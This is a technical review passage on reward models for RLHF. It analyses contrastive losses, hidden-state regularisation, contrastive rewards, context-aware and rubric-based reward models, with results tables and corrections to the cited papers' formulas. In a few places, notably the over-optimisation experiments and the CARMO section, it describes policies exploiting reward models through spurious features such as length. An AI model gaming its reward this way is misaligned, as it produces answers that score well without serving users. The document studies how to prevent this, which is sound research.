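Wang, Zheng and colleagues applied each method in two ways. The direct version compares the states of single answers. The other compares the differences h⁺ − h⁻ and h⁻ − h⁺, because the reward loss also depends on differences. A possible drawback of this second version with SimCSE is that SimCSE pushes the differences from separate pairs apart, while the scoring layer needs all the differences h⁺ − h⁻ to point partly the same way to rank every pair correctly. Both are possible in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the two losses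 work against each other.

All the reward models started from Llama 2 7B and trained for one epoch with a dropout rate of 0.05. β was 1 for SimCSE, 0.1 for SwAV on answers (with 50 prototypes) and 0.5 for SwAV on differences (with 20). In a two-dimensional map of the states, chosen and rejected answers overlapped less with SimCSE than without it. Rewards and returns were steadier during PPO training without a KL penalty. GPT-4 rated the resulting answers slightly better than those from the plain reward model, and direct SimCSE did best overall.

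### Do separated features generalise?

Wang, Zheng and colleagues introduced contrastive learning to improve generalisation, but their test provides little evidence about new kinds of data. They used 100 helpfulness prompts held out from HH-RLHF and 100 prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data. With 100 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a slight lead could be chance. GPT-4 seems adequate as the judge, since it agreed with human annotators 91% of the time and the annotators agreed with each other 93% of the time.

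The contrastive runs also differed from the others in more than the loss. They used batches of 16 instead of 32, so they made twice as many updates in one epoch. They also computed the ordinary reward loss on both the originals and the noisy copies, which can reduce overfitting by itself. A fair control would keep the smaller batches and the noisy copies but set β to zero.

Even a real separation of features helps on new data only if the training pairs cover the distinctions that matter there, because a model can separate answers by something that happens to predict the label in one dataset. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reports a relevant experiment, in which linear scoring layers were trained on fixed Llama 3.1 8B representations, with 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, and tested on UltraFeedback. Training on HH-RLHF or PKU-SafeRLHF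 produced fairly large reward gaps but lower accuracy than training on SHP. The comparisons in those two datasets had much weaker links to those in the test set, which the paper measures as "connectivity".

Later in 2024, Nath, Slack and colleagues at Scale AI ran a more thorough test. In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, they used the preference labels inside the contrastive loss. They borrowed the idea from *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which showed that the similarity of two learned representations can act as a value function, an estimate of how likely the current state is to lead to a goal. For text, the current state is the answer so far and the goal is a good finished answer.

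For each preference pair, the method picks two tokens from the chosen answer, one earlier and one later, and pulls their states together. It then picks one token from the chosen answer and one from the rejected answer and pushes those apart:

L_con = −log σ(f⁺) − log( 1 − σ(f⁻) )

Here f⁺ and f⁻ are the two cosine similarities. The published formula lacks the minus signs, so adding it as printed to a loss and minimising the total will train the opposite behaviour. When two solutions to a maths problem begin with the same words and go wrong only later, the method may still push apart states from their shared opening, which adds some noise.

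Nath and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter Code Llama model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to training problems from two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random correct solution scores higher than a random incorrect one. AUROC rose by about 0.05 on GSM8K and 0.09 on MATH, and by 0.04 on average on five other maths benchmarks.

Unlike pairwise accuracy, AUROC compared solutions to different problems here, because each problem had only one solution. The plain loss never trains the model to make such comparisons. Some of the gain may therefore come from scores that are more comparable across problems, which would not help rank two answers to the same problem.

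On HH-RLHF, with Llama 3 8B, pairwise accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.5%. This figure is more relevant to most reward models in 2026 than results on maths, where an automatic check can now reward correct answers directly. But the test pairs come from the same dataset as the training pairs.

Nath and colleagues also trained maths policies with PPO. The figures are percentages of problems solved, averaged over four runs for the contrastive and plain reward models:

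| Benchmark | Before training | DPO | PPO, plain reward model | PPO, contrastive reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 80.1 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| MATH | 43.6 | 44.8 | 43.4 | 45.1 |
| algebra222 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 65.8 | 70.9 |
| GSM-Hard | 60.1 | 59.9 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| ASDiv | 77.7 | 76.9 | 77.4 | 79.5 |
| MAWPS | 93.5 | 90.3 | 91.6 | 93.6 |
| SVAMP | 79.6 | 76.6 | 78.5 | 81.2 |

Training with the plain reward model made the policy slightly worse on four of the seven benchmarks. The contrastive reward model improved it on all seven, though only barely on MAWPS, and beat the plain one by 1.7 points on an average weighted towards larger benchmarks. This is decent evidence of transfer to new kinds of maths problem, but the results don't test transfer from maths to dialogue or from one group of annotators to another.

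The contrastive loss also helps evaluate answers before they are finished. Nath and colleagues took 50 solutions per problem and compared the state at each token with the average final state of the chosen training answers. They discarded solutions whose similarity fell below zero and took a majority vote among the rest. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 86.0% on GSM8K and from 55.6% to 59.6% on MATH. Stopping each discarded solution when its similarity first fell below zero would have saved 25.5% of the tokens on GSM8K and 55.6% on MATH.

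The same property means that an unfinished answer may score well because it looks likely to end well. Nath and colleagues note that this is wrong for tasks such as creative writing, where an incomplete text should get a low score.

### Hidden-state regularisation as a rival

A different approach tries to preserve features that the language model already has. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* that, in the usual design, the scoring vector v starts as random numbers. The first training steps therefore push the model's internal states in an arbitrary direction and can damage features learned in pretraining.

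Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) keeps the layer that predicts the next word, alongside the scoring layer, and trains both on the same internal states:

L = (1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_text

The simplest version of L_text raises the probability of the chosen answer, much as in supervised fine-tuning:

L_text = −log σ( b · log π(y⁺) )

where π is the probability from the next-word layer and b is a constant. For a long answer, log π is a large negative number and the expression is close to −b · log π(y⁺), the ordinary next-word loss multiplied by b. Two other versions use a DPO loss, with or without a reference model. Yang and colleagues derive these terms by training the reward model against an imagined policy that tries to exploit it. The final method only borrows the form of that result, since it lets the next-word layer and the scoring layer learn separately.

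They trained on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs, and tested on held-out pairs and on two sets with different prompts and answers. These are accuracies for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model:

| Training | Held-out, 400,000 pairs | HHH | MT-Bench | Held-out, 40,000 pairs | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Margin | 72.0 | 75.0 | 72.6 | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 |
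| Label smoothing | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| Three reward models | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

With the larger training set, GRM gained only 1.1 points on held-out pairs but 6.4 on HHH, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Freezing the language model and training only the scoring layer gave the lowest held-out accuracy, about 64%. The features therefore need to change during training, but only to a limited extent.

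GRM helped most when there was little training data. On RewardBench, GRM with a linear scoring layer raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 68.2 to 78.3 with 40,000 training pairs, but by only 3.2 points with 400,000. For the 2-billion-parameter model with 400,000 pairs, averaging three reward models scored 71.0, close to the best GRM's 71.5. The optimal transport margin of Li and colleagues later beat GRM's best score of 69.5 for the Gemma model with 40,000 pairs.

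Yang and colleagues also tested over-optimisation, using a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They labelled 20,000 pairs with it and trained reward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on those pairs. They then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 405 answers to each prompt. With the 7-billion-parameter models, the gold score of the picked answers rose by about 1.5 under GRM but only 0.5 under the plain model. In PPO, the gold score began to fall early under the plain model while the plain model's own score kept rising. Under GRM, both scores rose. With 25% of the labels swapped at random, GRM still reached a gold score above 1.0 without a marked decline, though real annotators' mistakes are rarely spread so evenly.

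None of these experiments compared GRM with a contrastive loss directly. On held-out pairs from the training distribution, the two methods made similar gains, though on different data and models: 2.3 points for the contrastive loss (Nath and colleagues) and 1.1 to 2.7 points for GRM (Yang and colleagues). The evidence on unfamiliar prompts is stronger for GRM, because Yang and colleagues tested it on several kinds of task and against several other methods. GRM also needs no extra data or second pass through the network.

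Later work gives GRM some further support. *reWordBench* (2025) took the ten highest-ranked scoring models on RewardBench on 2 December 2024 and kept the newest of each family. Two of the seven remaining models were GRM models. Leaderboard rank also depends on data and model size, so this shows adoption more than a better loss. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) supports the underlying idea more directly. It trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that success on familiar data often failed to carry over to other preference datasets. ANCHOR, a penalty on drifting too far from the pretrained representations, improved transfer while accuracy on familiar data stayed competitive.

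### Measuring the reward against baseline answers

The contrastive reward leaves the reward model alone and changes the number that the policy receives. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, proposed it in March 2024. Before reinforcement learning begins, the starting model writes k answers to every training prompt, and the reward model scores them. During PPO, the trainer subtracts their mean score from the score of each new answer:

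contrastive reward = r(x, y) − (1/k) · Σⱼ r(x, yⱼ_base)

A contrastive reward measures how much a new answer improves on the starting policy's answers to the same prompt. If five of these baseline answers score an average of 6 on an easy prompt and 1 on a hard one, a new answer scoring 6 gets a reward of 0 on the easy prompt and 5 on the hard one.

Shen and colleagues trained Llama 7B policies on HH-RLHF, OpenAI's Reddit summaries, and PKU's safety data. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. For the "human" figures, three people voted only on the cases that GPT-4 had left tied or inconsistent, so many of those verdicts are still GPT-4's. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses against ordinary PPO.

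| Task | With human votes | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 32.4 / 52.9 / 14.7 | 21.7 / 67.6 / 10.7 |
| Helpful dialogue | 48.0 / 22.5 / 29.5 | 20.6 / 68.6 / 10.8 |
| Summaries | 59.0 / 13.0 / 31.0 | 39.0 / 49.0 / 12.0 |
| PKU safety data | 36.7 / 32.7 / 30.6 | 24.7 / 58.3 / 17.6 |

Contrastive rewards lead on every row, but some of the figures may be unreliable. Another table in the same paper gives 58 / 7 / 35 for helpful dialogue, which is identical to the result against DPO on summaries and may be a copying error. The human-vote figures for summaries add up to 103%. The 6-point lead on the PKU data could be due to chance even if the sample was 300 prompts.

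UltraRM and PairRM, two public reward models trained on UltraFeedback, also served as judges. UltraRM preferred the contrastive policy to ordinary PPO in 54.4% of cases on HH-RLHF and 51.8% on the PKU data, while PairRM preferred it in 77.2% and 76.3%. In PairRM's comparisons, the contrastive policy beat ordinary PPO more often than it beat the starting model on all three datasets, which suggests that PPO had made the answers worse. But UltraRM's average scores show PPO clearly improving them, so at least one of them must be an unreliable judge here.

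With Mistral 7B, the MT-Bench score was 6.90, a negligible difference from the 6.88 for ordinary PPO. The improvement was much larger on RED-EVAL, a set of attempts to provoke dangerous answers, where attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time on average, compared with 11.6% after ordinary PPO.

Using more baseline answers seemed to improve results on helpful dialogue, where the lead over PPO grew from 2.9 points with one baseline answer to 18.5 with five. On summaries, the table marks the results for one and three baseline answers as gains, but the printed rates show more losses than wins in both cases.

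### Why subtraction leaves the best policy unchanged

Call the baseline b(x). It depends on the prompt and not on the answer that the policy is writing. For one prompt, the KL-penalised objective with the baseline is

J_b(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − b(x) ] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy and π₀ the starting model. The baseline is the same in every term of the sum, and the policy's probabilities add up to 1, so

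J_b(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀) − b(x) = J₀(π) − b(x)

Subtracting the baseline lowers every policy's expected reward on a given prompt by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. This also holds when averaging over prompts, even though the same network handles every prompt, because the average shifts by an amount that doesn't depend on the network's parameters.

The formula for the best unrestricted policy shows the same thing:

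π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting b(x) from every score multiplies both the numerators and Z(x) by e^(−b(x)/λ), so the factor cancels. For example, with λ = 1 and two answers to which the starting model assigns equal probability, scores of 3 and 1 give probabilities of 88% and 12%. Subtracting 1.5 from both scores gives 1.5 and −0.5, which produce the same probabilities.

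This conflicts with the explanation that Shen and colleagues offer. They present a theorem for rewards of 0 or 1, which says that the average contrastive reward equals

(1 − c₀ − c₁) · P(r ≠ r_base) · (2p − 1)

where c₀ and c₁ are the reward model's two error rates and p is the chance that the policy's answer is truly good. They conclude that the method reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. But the formula fails in a simple case. Take a perfect reward model, a policy that is right half the time and baseline answers that are always wrong. The average contrastive reward is 0.5, while the formula gives 0. And whatever the average is, subtracting a constant can't correct a reward model that ranks two answers the wrong way round.

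Some algorithms already remove any such constant. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes each answer's advantage, the number that drives its update, as

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the group ) / ( standard deviation of the group )

Subtracting the baseline b(x) from every score lowers the group mean by b(x) and doesn't change the standard deviation. Each advantage Aᵢ stays the same, so a developer who uses GRPO gains nothing from scoring baseline answers first. The baseline also cancels in versions that only subtract the group mean. The cancellation fails if the trainer clips the scores between subtracting the baseline and computing the mean.

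### What the baseline can still affect

PPO only approximates the best policy, and it learns from noisy samples, so the baseline can matter in practice. Suppose a policy's only parameter is the log odds of writing answer A rather than answer B. It writes each with equal probability, and they score 11 and 9. A sample of A then gives a gradient of 0.5 × 11 = 5.5, and a sample of B gives −0.5 × 9 = −4.5. The average, 0.5, correctly favours A, but each sample is 5 away from it. Subtracting a baseline of 10 from the scores gives a gradient of 0.5 for both samples.

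The saving shrinks as training goes on. The baseline answers come from the starting model, so their mean reward falls below the current policy's as the policy improves. GRPO avoids this by computing its group mean from the current policy's answers. Shen and colleagues suggest renewing the baseline answers after each round of training, which would keep their mean closer to the current policy's.

For the same purpose, PPO also trains a value network to predict the reward and subtracts its prediction. If the predictions were perfect, subtracting a baseline as well would make no difference. Early in training they are poor, and the baseline helps because the network no longer has to learn each prompt's typical score. But Shen and colleagues initialized their value network from the reward model, which predicts raw scores, so subtracting a baseline may have made its first predictions worse.

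When the trainer clips rewards, an otherwise harmless constant offset can erase differences between answers. If rewards are capped at 5, answers scoring 6 and 8 both receive 5. Subtracting a baseline of 7 before clipping gives −1 and 1, which preserves the difference. Wang, Zheng and colleagues clipped reward scores at 0.8 in one of their set-ups, where an offset of a few points would matter a great deal.

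Normalising rewards across a whole batch has a similar effect. Suppose scores average 0 on half the prompts and 10 on the other half, with a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt. The overall standard deviation is about 5.1, and dividing by it shrinks the useful differences within each prompt about fivefold. Subtracting each prompt's baseline first brings the standard deviation down to about 1. The reward then counts about five times as much relative to the KL penalty, which changes the best policy as a smaller λ would.

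Shen and colleagues made such a change of scale in their experiments. They dropped the usual division by a running standard deviation and multiplied the contrastive reward by the ratio of the raw reward's running mean to the contrastive reward's running mean. If those means are 8 and 2, the factor is 4, which has the same effect as a KL penalty a quarter as strong. At the start of training the policy is the same as the baseline model, so the average contrastive reward should be close to zero. The ratio can then become huge or negative, so an implementation needs to limit it. To isolate the benefit of subtracting the baseline, a developer would have to compare the subtraction with ordinary PPO at several KL penalty strengths.

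Discounting, which reduces the value of later rewards, also invalidates the proof. Shen and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.95, though they may have swapped it with a neighbouring setting that is usually 0.95. If the factor applies to every token, a score of 5 at the end of an answer is worth 2.99 ten tokens earlier and 1.79 twenty tokens earlier. This creates an incentive for short answers whenever scores are positive. Subtracting a baseline of 5 from that score removes the incentive.

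Any of these effects might explain why Shen and colleagues saw the largest improvements on prompts where the starting model had scored poorly. In exact training, the average gradient on a prompt doesn't depend on its baseline, so any shift of effort towards hard prompts must come from another part of the procedure.

The invariance proof doesn't cover every method that uses the name "contrastive reward". *CLIPO* (2026) trains an extra network layer on the policy's sampled solutions to place correct ones close together, and computes its reward from the distances. That reward differs between two answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't cancel in GRPO and can change which policy is best. A developer therefore has to test it as a new reward.

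## Giving the reward model a written context

Margins, weights and contrastive losses do not change the reward model's input, so they cannot supply hidden context. A developer who knows the circumstances behind people's choices can add a written description of those circumstances to the input.

### How the context enters the input

The added context is ordinary text. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) put it before the conversation, in an instruction to give the answer that a reasonable person would score highest under the stated criteria or context. The conversation and the answer follow, and the model computes a single score, r(x, z, y), which enters the usual loss.

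The context z can be a criterion, which is a sentence stating what matters in the answer. It can also be a scenario, which describes the situation behind the prompt and leaves the criterion implicit. Two other options are a system prompt, which gives the developer's instructions for every conversation in a product, and a profile of one user, which applies to everything that user asks.

In one of Pitis and colleagues' examples, the prompt is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers vitamin C and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada, and the other covers sales and supply chains. The first answer is better under a criterion about nutrition and history, and the second is better under one about economic impact.

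If the data contain one judgement of each kind, the lowest average loss a plain pairwise reward model can reach is 0.693, at a gap of 0. A model that takes the criterion as input can give the pair a gap of +2 under one criterion and −2 under the other, for a loss of 0.127 in both cases.

A context can change the ranking of two answers only if it affects their scores differently. Adding 3 to both scores, for example, would leave the difference between them unchanged. A transformer can learn to adjust the scores differently because it processes each answer together with the context, but neither the architecture nor the loss guarantees that it will. Since the context can also raise or lower scores overall, a developer should use the same context to score all candidate answers to a prompt, including the groups of answers that GRPO compares.

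### Errors in judging and errors in inferring

Users often leave the context unstated, so something has to infer it. Pitis and colleagues derived a bound that separates the resulting errors. They assume that the right gap for a prompt is the average over its possible contexts, weighted by how probable each one is:

Δ = Σ_z p(z) · Δ_z

Here p(z) is the true probability of context z given the prompt, and Δ_z is the true reward gap in that context. The model has its own estimates of both, marked with a hat:

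Δ̂ = Σ_z p̂(z) · Δ̂_z

Subtracting the second line from the first, then adding and subtracting Σ p(z) · Δ̂_z, gives

Δ − Δ̂ = Σ_z p(z) · (Δ_z − Δ̂_z) + Σ_z (p(z) − p̂(z)) · Δ̂_z

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ_z p(z) · |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ_z |Δ̂_z| · |p(z) − p̂(z)|

The first sum is the error in judging the answers once the context is known. The second is the error in inferring the context, which has the most weight in contexts where the model rates the answers very differently.

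Suppose a prompt has two possible contexts, with gaps of +2 and −2, and the model predicts both gaps exactly. The contexts' true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, but the model reverses them. The correct average gap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, and the model's is −0.4, so the error is 0.8. In the bound, the judging term is 0 and the inference term is 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8. The error equals the bound, and the model picks the wrong answer even though its predicted gap is correct in each context.

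The bound can also be far too loose. If both gaps were +2, mixing up the contexts would do no harm, but the bound would still be 0.8. A small average error can also hide large errors within each context. A plain model trained on votes from the original mixture would learn a gap of about 0.31, close to the correct average of 0.4. That gap is off by 1.7 for people in the first context and by 2.3 for people in the second, where it also has the wrong sign.

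Which of the two errors dominates depends on how specific the context is. With no context, all of the error comes from judging the answers. At the other extreme, the context could be "the preferred response is" followed by one of the answers. Judging is then trivial, but inferring such a context is as hard as writing the best answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes.

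### Pairs whose winner reverses

To test whether reward models use context, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which only the context determines which answer is preferred. They started with about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts that had no explicitly correct answer. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two good answers and two criteria, each favouring a different answer. The instructions required the criteria to concern different qualities, which ruled out direct opposites such as concise and detailed. GPT-4 Turbo then filtered the results, wrote a scenario that implied each criterion without stating it, and filtered again. The final dataset has 10,167 paired examples for training and 1,000 for testing, with no prompts shared between the two sets.

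The researchers checked 100 examples of each kind without seeing the labels, and agreed with the label on 97% of the criteria examples and 95% of the scenario examples. They had aimed for clear cases, so the test is easier than judging most real disagreements about answers.

They then fine-tuned an existing Mistral-based reward model with 7 billion parameters on about 34,000 examples. These were one randomly chosen criterion and one randomly chosen scenario from each training pair, plus 13,333 UltraFeedback pairs with a generic context such as "Overall quality". The table gives pairwise accuracy.

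| Test set | Existing model, no context | Existing model, with context | Fine-tuned model, with context | GPT-4 Turbo, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal pairs, criteria | 0.510 | 0.867 | 0.985 | 0.901 |
| Reversal pairs, scenarios | 0.510 | 0.749 | 0.962 | 0.748 |
| Multifaceted Bench | 0.516 | 0.679 | 0.787 | 0.640 |
| Preference Bench | 0.894 | 0.915 | 0.919 | 0.860 |

The existing model already made good use of a criterion it had never trained on. Fine-tuning helped more with scenarios, where the model has to infer what matters. But the first two test sets come from the same generator as the training data. Multifaceted Bench is better evidence because another team wrote its system prompts, and accuracy there rose from 0.679 to 0.787. Preference Bench includes a context for each pair, but the existing model scored 0.894 without it, so it is a weak test of how well a model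 uses context.

The composition of the training data also mattered. When Pitis and colleagues instead trained on 40,000 examples from Preference Bench's companion training set, accuracy on Multifaceted Bench fell to 0.641, below the starting model's 0.679. Training pairs with a context attached don't necessarily teach a model to use the context, because if the same answer would be preferred anyway, the model can lower its loss without using it. Fine-tuning on the reversal pairs also helped a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model, whose accuracy rose from 0.761 to 0.968 on criteria and from 0.597 to 0.681 on Multifaceted Bench.

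### When another model supplies the context

Real preference data rarely come with a context. Pitis and colleagues took 1,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4 write a criterion for each. They gave GPT-4 the prompt and both answers but not the vote. It picked a winner, then wrote a criterion that would lead another judge to the same choice. With these criteria, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose from 0.772 to 0.781, and the existing model's rose from 0.776 to 0.793. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.013, so neither gain is large enough to rely on.

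In a second version, GPT-4 also saw which answer the person had chosen, and the fine-tuned model reached 0.909. GPT-4 therefore wrote the criterion knowing the vote that the criterion would help predict, and no such vote exists for the new answers that a policy generates. The figure roughly estimates how well the model would do if the criterion were inferred almost perfectly, but it is probably too high even for that, since a criterion can hint at the chosen answer without being the person's reason for choosing it.

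Context that a developer writes by hand for each type of task avoids this problem. For RewardBench, Pitis and colleagues wrote one sentence of context per group of prompts, for example that the code should work and be free of bugs. With this context, accuracy rose from 0.838 to 0.871. On the much smaller HHH set, it rose from 0.887 to 0.919, which is about seven more correct answers.

A profile is harder to write but covers many prompts. GPT-4 Turbo relabelled the reversal test set from the viewpoint of five invented users, and the fine-tuned model tried to predict those labels. GPT-4 also tried to reconstruct each profile from a few of the user's choices. These are the average accuracies:

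| Information about the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.528 |
| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 0.637 |
| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 0.696 |
| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 0.762 |
| The true profile | 0.803 |

On average, a profile inferred from two of a user's choices gave about 40% of the benefit of the true profile, and one inferred from 32 choices gave about 85%. The benefit varied widely between users. For one user, accuracy rose from 0.313 without a profile to 0.764 with 32 choices, while for another it rose only from 0.530 to 0.605. Real users would probably need more choices, because GPT-4 both made these users' choices and inferred their profiles, and the researchers had dropped candidate profiles whose choices depended too much on the order of the answers.

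### Instructions that models ignored

Pitis and colleagues also tried two contexts that should override a model's general sense of quality. The nonsense criterion called for a nonsensical response and a random rating, so agreement with the original labels should fall to 0.50. The reversed criterion called for bad examples and higher ratings for poor responses. A model with an accuracy of 0.772 that followed it fully would score 1 − 0.772 = 0.228.

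| Model | Nonsense, Chatbot Arena | Nonsense, Preference Bench | Reversed, Chatbot Arena | Reversed, Preference Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing Mistral reward model | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.648 | 0.505 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.535 | 0.542 | 0.518 | 0.293 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8B | 0.543 | 0.738 | 0.698 | 0.865 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.498 | 0.493 | 0.393 | 0.309 |

Under the reversed criterion, the existing model still preferred the better answer in almost two-thirds of the Chatbot Arena pairs. The fine-tuned model did better, but its score fell only to about chance, well above 0.228. A model can therefore score 0.985 on criteria for choosing between two good answers and still fail when a criterion conflicts with its general preferences. The nonsense results are harder to interpret because that criterion combines praise for nonsense with an instruction to rate at random. A model that followed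 only the first part would prefer the worse answer and score below 0.50.

### Criteria written for each prompt

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, automate the writing of criteria. A language model reads the prompt and lists what a good answer needs, such as logical flow or depth of explanation. It then scores the answer on each criterion and adds up the results:

S = Σⱼ βⱼ · sⱼ

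where sⱼ is the score on criterion j and βⱼ is its weight. CARMO is a generative reward model, so it needs no training on preference pairs, although Gupta and colleagues also trained smaller models to imitate it. In some settings the criteria writer also sees a reference answer.

One version writes criteria and scores an answer in a single call, so it may score two answers to the same prompt against different criteria. The other sets the criteria first and then applies them to every answer. With GPT-4o, the second version did better on almost every part of RewardBench.

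CARMO is meant to prevent a reward model from relying on spurious features. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe. If the training data favoured lists, a reward model may give a superficial outline a high score, and the policy will learn to write outlines. Explicit criteria such as depth should make the score depend more on the content.

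Their first theorem compares two linear models of the true reward with the same number of features. The model that includes some spurious features, whose correlation with the true reward is close to zero, has a larger mean squared error than the model with only relevant features. For example, suppose the features are independent and each relevant one has a correlation of 0.4 with the true reward. Four relevant features leave 1 − 4 × 0.16 = 36% of the variance unexplained. If two of the four are spurious, 68% remains unexplained.

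The theorem assumes that every criterion CARMO generates is relevant, which is what needs to be shown. It also assumes that spurious features do harm by taking the place of useful ones. But with plenty of data, a linear model could keep all the useful features and give the spurious ones a weight near zero. Reward hacking usually happens instead because a feature such as length predicts quality in the training data but stops doing so once the policy exploits it.

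The second theorem shows that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, some possible true reward has no correlation with any of them. This is correct, but the same argument applies to CARMO, because its total score is also a function of the prompt and the answer, and some possible reward is uncorrelated with it. Gupta and colleagues present the theorems as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as proof that such criteria do badly in practice.

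Their policy experiments are more useful. They relabelled UltraFeedback with CARMO and trained policies with DPO. Llama 3 8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 19.3%, compared with 16.9% with the original labels, and Mistral 7B's was 18.0%, compared with 16.6%. The gains on Arena-Hard were 1.0 and 1.2 points. The improvements are modest, and some of them may come from GPT-4 Turbo, which did the relabelling. A fair control would have GPT-4 Turbo relabel the same pairs without generated criteria.

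### Principles and rubrics in 2025 and 2026

More recent reward models take a principle or a rubric as their context. A principle is a general rule, such as clarity, that can apply to many prompts. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually for one prompt.

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter generative reward model that reads a principle, a prompt and a list of answers, reasons about them, and then scores and ranks the answers. Training used 150 principles, and the test used 50 others. The model ranked 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for the language model it was built on and 82.5% for GPT-4.1. Without principles in training or testing, accuracy fell to 67.4%. The training and test labels combined the judgements of four language models, including GPT-4.1. Two people then checked every test ranking, and the researchers kept only those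 that both accepted.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, took their principles from human comments instead. HelpSteer3 includes written feedback on each answer, and a language model extracted principles from it, such as "accuracy of information: yes". It had to quote the supporting passage. The NVIDIA team kept only principles that had a close match in the comments of all the other annotators, which cut 1.2 million to about 100,000. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model to predict whether an answer satisfies a given principle, and used the log odds as the reward:

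r(x, z, y) = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

An answer with a 90% chance of satisfying the principle scores 2.20, and one with a 50% chance scores 0. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this score means the same thing for every prompt if the probabilities are accurate.

The team compared the principle model with a Bradley-Terry model trained on similar data, with the same prompts and answers. The principle model scored 83.6 on RM-Bench, and the Bradley-Terry model scored 78.5. On JudgeBench, which mainly tests correctness, the scores were 76.3 and 68.9. The team gave the principle model whichever principle best described each category. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category instead, its scores fell to 81.9 on RM-Bench and 70.9 on JudgeBench. Choosing the principle by category therefore accounts for about a third of its lead on RM-Bench and almost three-quarters of its lead on JudgeBench.

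They also built PrincipleBench to test whether reward models follow principles. The principle model scored 91.6, but the Bradley-Terry model scored 89.5 without being given any principle, a difference of about ten of the 487 pairs. A model can do well on this benchmark without using the principle, because an answer that repeats itself or leaves out key information is usually worse by any standard.

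A rubric can combine several criteria into one reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out a common formula:

R = [ Σ_{w>0} w · g + Σ_{w<0} |w| · (1 − g) ] / Σ |w|

Each criterion has a weight w, which is negative for undesirable properties. A language model acting as verifier sets g to 1 if the criterion holds and to 0 if it doesn't. A medical rubric might have a weight of 5 for giving the safe dose, 3 for advising when to see a doctor and −4 for inventing a side effect. An answer that gives only the dose earns 5 points for the dose and 4 for not inventing a side effect, so it scores (5 + 4) / 12 = 0.75. An empty answer still scores 4 / 12 = 0.33, because it invents nothing. The reward also depends on the verifier, which a developer could check before training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* does this by comparing candidate verifiers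 with the majority vote of a reference panel on 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts.

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write a rubric from the prompt and another to compare two answers using it. Their rubrics separate hard rules, such as a limit on the number of paragraphs, from broader principles, such as original language. The two models, each with 8 billion parameters, together averaged 70.1 across a set of reward benchmarks. The same language model averaged only 57.7 when it wrote and applied its own rubrics without this training.

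### Whether the policies improved

Policies trained with these reward models usually improved, though few experiments isolate the effect of the context. The table compares the starting policy with two trained versions. The conventional reward model is the Bradley-Terry model from *RLBFF* for the Qwen3 policy and Skywork's reward model for the Qwen2.5 policy.

| Policy and training | Benchmark | Before | Conventional reward model | Principles or rubrics |
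|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, GRPO (Wang, Zeng and colleagues) | Arena Hard v2 | 44.0 | 47.5 | 55.6 |
| | WildBench | 67.6 | 67.4 | 70.3 |
| | MT-Bench | 9.38 | 9.45 | 9.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO (Liu and colleagues) | IFEval | 77.3 | 76.0 | 79.5 |
| | Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 52.9 |
| | Arena-Hard, corrected for style | 42.8 | 50.3 | 53.1 |
| | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 36.2 | 41.5 | 41.3 |

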